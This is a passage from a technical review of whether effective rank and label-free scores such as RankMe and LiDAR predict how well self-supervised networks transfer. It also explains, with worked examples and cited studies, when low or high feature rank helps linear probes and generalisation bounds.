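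| Networks | Tau, RankMe | Tau, RankMe on altered images | Tau, LiDAR | Loss, RankMe | Loss, RankMe on altered images | Loss, LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, settings varied one at a time | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 13.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| I-JEPA, settings chosen at random | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 7.8 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 11.7 | 8.9 | 1.0 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

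In every row, the network with the highest LiDAR score is at least as good as the one with the highest RankMe score. LiDAR's advantage in tau nearly disappears for I-JEPA with random settings, where RankMe on altered images does better. RankMe has a high tau in that row but a loss of 15.6 points, so a score can order most networks correctly and still put a poor one first. The loss matters more to a developer who will train only one final network.

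For VICReg, tau after 100 epochs was 0.21 for RankMe and 0.81 for LiDAR. RankMe did much worse here than in the results of Garrido and colleagues, who report that using it led to near-optimal choices for VICReg. Thilak and colleagues point out that varying one setting at a time, with the others already tuned, is a somewhat contrived test. They also found that I-JEPA's rank rose early in training and then fell quickly, while accuracy peaked far from the point of highest rank.

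With VICReg, LiDAR worked well on the representations, but its correlation with accuracy could be negative on the high-dimensional embeddings. It also needs more computation because it inverts a large matrix. LiDAR depends on how each method alters its inputs, so Thilak and colleagues, like Garrido and colleagues, compare only networks trained with the same method.

### When the scores fail

Anyone choosing among public models has to compare models trained with different methods, even if the inventors of the scores advise against it. Arputharaj and colleagues compared 32 self-supervised networks in this way. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and linear-probe accuracy.

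| Dataset | RankMe | Stable rank | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 0.66 | −0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.33 | 0.43 | −0.46 |
| Food-101 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.73 |
| Flowers-102 | −0.18 | 0.89 | −0.88 |
| Places-365 | 0.41 | 0.52 | −0.52 |
| EuroSAT | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

RankMe's correlation with transfer performance is statistically significant only on Places-365 and EuroSAT. The correlation for stable rank, which depends only on the largest direction's share of the variance, is significant on all six datasets. Both measure spread, so the result is consistent with the idea that spread-out features transfer better. It suggests that one dominant direction harms transfer more than differences among the weak directions do, at least when comparing networks trained with different methods. The individual correlations are imprecise because they come from only 32 networks.

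How well rank predicts transfer also depends on the task the model is transferred to. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, followed 16 methods through training. While classification improved, performance on segmentation, which labels every part of an image, got worse late in training. The average tau between each score and segmentation performance on four datasets was −0.02 for α-ReQ, −0.08 for RankMe and −0.30 for LiDAR. Part of the problem was that the scores were computed on whole-image features. When they were computed on the features of individual patches, the averages rose to 0.14, 0.24 and 0.33, respectively.

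Their own score adds to the entropy rank a measure of how well clusters of patches separate, and reaches 0.57. Rank can detect the dimensional collapse of patch features that occurred in MoCo v3, but the separation measure is needed to detect the failure in DINO, where clusters became harder to separate. Choosing checkpoints with the combined score improved segmentation by 3.0 points on average, compared with 3.6 when choosing with labels. For I-JEPA on the COCO-Stuff dataset, it raised the segmentation score from 34.0 to 39.6. The combined score still failed on DINO, where its tau was close to zero on two of the four datasets.

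Neither study could check whether a network had lost something it had learned, because nobody knows exactly what a network should learn from photographs. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) used artificial images generated from three known factors, two for shape and one for energy. Kakati trained small encoders on these images with a reduced version of LeJEPA, a joint-embedding predictive method, and fitted linear probes at each checkpoint to predict the factors from the features. In nine of ten runs, the probes' accuracy rose, fell abruptly and never returned to its peak. Almost every time, the network lost the same combination of factors.

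RankMe rose during these declines. In a closer check of 13 declining runs, it ended higher in all of them, and in 11 after Kakati subtracted the mean. Eight of eleven label-free scores, including RankMe and LiDAR, were better for the declining runs than for comparable runs that did not decline. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest RankMe always selected one at or after the start of the decline. The typical loss was 0.21 in R², the share of a factor's variance that the probes explain, which was no better than taking the last checkpoint.

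The training loss was misleading in the same way. *LeJEPA* proposes this loss as a label-free guide and reports that, after rescaling, it has a correlation of nearly 99% with later accuracy. But that figure compares networks trained with different settings, while Kakati followed single runs over time. A score can rank finished networks correctly and still miss a decline during one network's training. Kakati's result comes from one image generator, and the decline disappeared when the two views of an image no longer shared exactly the same shape. The result does not show how common such declines are on photographs.

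Rank predicts poor transfer more reliably when the representations collapse. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, trained I-JEPA on images and a close copy of it on text. The image network's rank did not collapse. In the text network, the effective rank degenerated, the vectors of different sentences became nearly parallel, and transfer was poor. They attribute this to the prediction task, because a hidden word often has several plausible replacements and the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of their vectors. The network can reduce its error further by giving the replacements similar vectors, which removes distinctions that later tasks need. Dinh and Vo chose the learning-rate schedule to make the collapse easy to observe, so the timing may differ in other runs, but the pattern recurred with five different samples of text.

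### Why high rank is the good sign here

For supervised networks, low rank was instead seen as a possible good sign, because the network might have dropped irrelevant detail. The difference comes from the labels, which determine what a supervised network can discard. A CIFAR-10 classifier can map all trucks to the same representation without losing accuracy on its own task, and if the discarded details were noise, it may generalise better.

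A self-supervised network has no labels to show which differences between images matter. Its training teaches it to ignore only what the alterations change, such as the position of the crop or the exact colours. Any other difference might matter to a later task, so if the representation has no variance in some direction, the network has probably lost a distinction it could have used. The comparison by Arputharaj and colleagues is consistent with this. Stable rank predicted accuracy on all six datasets for self-supervised networks. For 209 supervised networks, it was a significant predictor on only three, and on EuroSAT a higher stable rank went with lower accuracy.

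## Why can both low and high rank help?

Lowering the rank of a network's features can reduce one kind of error in a model fitted to them while increasing another. If the features lack a direction that the task depends on, the model cannot recover that signal. If they include many directions that matter little, the model has to estimate a weight for each one from a limited number of labels, and every estimate adds error. Low rank therefore tends to help when labels are scarce and the features retain the useful directions, while high rank tends to help when labels are plentiful or when nobody knows which directions the task will need.

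### A worked example

Suppose a task depends on 100 independent Gaussian directions. Ten of them carry 0.9 of the signal variance, and the other ninety share the remaining 0.1 equally. The labels also contain noise with variance 1. A researcher fits a linear model by least squares to k of these directions, strongest first, using n labelled examples. The excess error is the average squared error on new inputs minus the noise variance, which no model can avoid:

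$\text{excess error} = b + (1+b)\,\frac{k}{n-k-1}$

The term b is the signal variance in the directions left out. It appears twice because the missing signal adds error directly and also acts as extra noise when the model estimates the other weights. The formula holds for any k up to n − 2 and follows from a theorem in *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019).

| Labelled examples | Excess error, 10 directions | Excess error, 100 directions |
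|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.01 |
| 1,001 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 20,000 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

A model that ignores the features and always predicts the average label has an excess error of 1. With 200 labels, using all 100 directions is therefore no better than using none, while using ten works well. With 20,000 labels, estimating 100 weights adds almost no error, but the ten-direction model still has the 0.1 error from the directions it omits.

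The formula also gives a rule for single directions. Adding one with signal variance s lowers the error only if

$s > \frac{1+b}{n-k-1}$

Each of the ninety weak directions has s ≈ 0.0011. After the first ten directions, the right-hand side is 0.0058 with 200 labels and 0.00006 with 20,000. With 1,001 labels the two sides are equal, and using any number of directions from 10 to 100 gives the same error.

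The formula does not depend on how much the features vary along each direction, because an unpenalised linear probe can rescale each one. A layer with 100 directions may have a 99% threshold rank of 10, but the probe still has 100 weights to fit unless the researcher discards the weak directions or penalises large weights.

### Which directions are kept

The example assumes that the researcher knows which directions are strongest. Belkin and colleagues call this "prescient" selection and compare it with choosing features at random. In their illustration there are 100 features, 40 labelled examples and a noise variance of 0.04. The signal variance totals 1 and falls with the square of a feature's position in the ranking. Their formulas give these errors, now including the noise:

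| Features used | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.04 |
| The 14 most useful | 0.12 |
| 14 chosen at random | 1.40 |
| All 100 | 0.67 |

Two models with the same number of features differ more than tenfold in error. If the researcher can only choose features at random, using all 100 is best.

Using all 100 features means fitting more weights than there are examples, so many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly, and the model uses the set with the smallest sum of squares. As the number of features grows, the average error becomes infinite near 40, the number of examples, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent. Probes on neural networks are often in this range, since a layer can easily have more features than a small task has labels.

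Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, so it may keep the ones least related to the label, as Xu and Hsu (2019) point out in *On the number of variables to use in principal component regression*. They avoid this worst case by averaging over tasks with random weights, so that every direction matters a little. On average over these tasks, when variances follow a power law and labels have no noise, using every component beats using any number of components below the number of examples. If noise dominates, the best model uses almost no components.

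Training already fixes much of this choice. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier with compressed late layers can have b near zero on its own task but a much larger b on CIFAR-100. For a self-supervised network, any dropped direction may increase b on a later task.

### Learning the directions from unlabelled data

Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, work out the trade-off when the directions themselves must be learned. Their model has two stages:

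1. Principal component analysis of $n_u$ unlabelled inputs with p features finds the m strongest components. The inputs are Gaussian, with variance $\lambda$ along one dominant direction and 1 along all the others.
2. Linear regression on those m components fits a separate set of $n_l$ labelled examples. These inputs also have one dominant direction, which may differ from that of the unlabelled data.

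They derive exact errors in the limit where p, m, $n_u$ and $n_l$ all grow in proportion. The error in the fitted weights has three terms:

- **Missing signal** is the part of the true weights that the model cannot recover, because it lies in discarded components or because there are too few labels to determine it.
- **Leaked signal** arises when discarded components are correlated with kept ones, so that the regression credits some of their signal to the wrong features. It was small in the cases that Njaradi and colleagues plotted.
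- **Variance** is the cost of estimating m weights from noisy labels. It grows without limit as m approaches $n_l$.

The leaked term vanishes when unlabelled data is unlimited, both stages have the same dominant direction, and m is below $n_l$. The excess error is then $b + (b+\sigma^2)\,m/(n_l - m)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. This is the worked example's formula for large samples.

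With limited unlabelled data, the first component may point the wrong way. Its squared overlap with the true dominant direction, which is 1 for a perfect match, is

$c = \frac{1 - \gamma/(\lambda-1)^2}{1 + \gamma/(\lambda-1)}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{p}{n_u}$

and it is zero once $\gamma$ reaches $(\lambda-1)^2$. Take 500 features, $\lambda$ = 5, noise variance 1 and a task that depends only on the dominant direction, with true weights of squared length 9. With 100 labels, the theory gives the following excess errors. Always predicting the average would give 45.

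| Unlabelled inputs | Squared overlap | Excess error, one component | Excess error, all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 28.1 | 11.4 |
| 500 | 0.75 | 2.8 | 11.4 |
| 3,000 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 11.4 |

One component outperforms the full representation once there are more than about 120 unlabelled inputs. With fewer inputs, compression discards most of the signal because there is too little data to locate it.

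Njaradi and colleagues find the same pattern when they search over all representation sizes. Strong compression works best when pretraining data are abundant and labels are few, which they consider the usual situation in modern machine learning. Larger representations work best when pretraining data are limited or labels are plentiful.

The boundaries depend on how well the task matches the dominant direction. Suppose pretraining data are unlimited. If only half the squared length of the true weights lies along that direction, the full 500 features are the best choice above about 610 labels. If all of it does, compression is better however many labels there are. Noisier labels also favour compression.

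Some of this benefit is available without reducing the rank. When Njaradi and colleagues added a penalty on large weights to the regression, compression helped in a narrower range of conditions. Their theory also does not predict that a layer with a lower threshold rank will do better, because their variable m is the number of components passed to the regression, not the effective rank of the features.

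### Autoencoders and language models

Njaradi and colleagues tested the theory on trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input through a narrow middle layer. They compared the middle-layer width that gave the lowest error on new data with the width the theory predicts. With 200 features, the two widths differed on average by 8.9% of the number of features for linear autoencoders and 18.7% for non-linear ones. Direct simulations of the theory's own procedure differed from its predictions by 8.1%, so the linear autoencoders matched the theory about as closely as could be expected. The non-linear ones departed from it mainly when unlabelled data were scarce, and the researchers attribute part of the gap to memorisation of the training inputs.

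They also examined Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512 features in its last layer, using checkpoints from different points in training to stand in for different amounts of pretraining data. At each checkpoint they found the principal components of features from pretraining text, kept the first m, and trained a linear probe on SST-2, the positive-or-negative sentiment task. With 2,000 labelled sentences, checkpoints with longer pretraining did best with stronger compression, meaning a smaller m. With the full set of 67,349, little or no compression was best. With 100, the best m was again large but unstable between runs.

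Probes of the best size matched or beat probes on all the features at every label count. This is weak evidence for compression, because Njaradi and colleagues chose the size by the same validation accuracy they report, and the full size was one of the options.

The best size varied widely between tasks. The next table shows it for some of the nine tasks in GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, averaged over checkpoints, label counts and random seeds. The experimenters made the labels noisier by replacing 80% of the training labels with random ones.

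| Task | Best size, original labels | Best size, 80% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 432 | 306 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 327 | 154 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 128 | 113 |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 14 | 14 |
| WNLI (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 12 | 37 |

Averaged over the nine tasks, noise reduced the best size by 40%, and by 51% in a larger Pythia model, as the theory predicts. WNLI is an exception, which Njaradi and colleagues attribute to its small training set of 634 examples. The number of training examples explains only some of the spread between tasks. CoLA has more examples than RTE but a much smaller best size. A very small best size may also mean that the features contain little that helps with the task. No single rank would suit all these tasks, even though the features come from the same network.

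### Low rank in generalisation bounds

Another argument for low rank comes from bounds on the generalisation gap, the difference between test loss and training loss. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* proves a bound for fully connected networks that, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, has the form

$\text{gap} \lesssim \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l} r_l\,(d_{l-1} + d_l)\right)^{1/2}$

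where n is the number of training examples, $d_l$ is the width of layer l and $r_l$ measures how many directions the features entering that layer use. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has almost 17 million weights. If its inputs vary in only 12 directions, the training outputs depend on only about 49,000 combinations of those weights. The $d_l$ term counts these combinations, and the $d_{l-1}$ term covers the cost of specifying which 12 directions they are.

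The underlying effective rank comes from the feature Gram matrix, the table of inner products between features over the training inputs, with no centring. The paper multiplies this matrix by factors for the depth of the network and the sensitivity of its output to changes at that layer. It then counts the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ for which

$\lambda_k R^2 \ge \frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2}$

where R limits the size of the weights and $\varepsilon$ is the precision at which the bound describes the network. The cut-off is absolute, so shrinking all the features can lower the rank, unlike the 99% count.

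This effective rank falls during training, and it falls further in larger networks. After training on MNIST, a layer with 64 units had an effective rank of 61, and the corresponding layer with 4,096 units had 59. The total over all layers was 4,970 in the smaller network and 3,908 in the larger one, although the larger had 19 times as many weights. But the gap between training and test error did not shrink, at 2.05 points for the smaller network and 2.10 for the larger. Results for ResNets on CIFAR-10 fit the theory better. As depth increased from 20 layers to 110, the gap fell from 7.5 points to 5.8, and the sum inside the bound fell from 8.8 million to 2.6 million.

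Some of the measured compression does not come from the features. Every ResNet's first layer receives the same CIFAR-10 images, yet the effective rank of that input is 384 in the 20-layer network and 0 in the 110-layer one. The difference must come from the scaling factors or from $\varepsilon$, which the experimenters tuned for each network. The 384 is also the highest value their approximation could give for this layer.

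The bound is still too loose to guarantee anything about these networks. It assumes a loss between 0 and 1, but for the 110-layer ResNet, dividing 2.6 million by the 50,000 training images and taking the square root gives about 7. The general theorem also uses the features of the whole input distribution, which nobody can observe. Another version needs only the training features, but it requires unseen inputs to stay mostly within the directions that the training inputs use. The paper leaves open when this holds. This assumption is demanding for last layers, where test features often scatter more widely than training features.

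Even a tight bound of this form would not cover new tasks, because it compares training and test loss on the same distribution and labels. Discarding all variation within a class makes the bound smaller, even if a later task needs that variation. A similar bound for a linear probe on the later task would limit the error from estimating the probe's weights, but not the probe's training loss, which would be high without the discarded variation.
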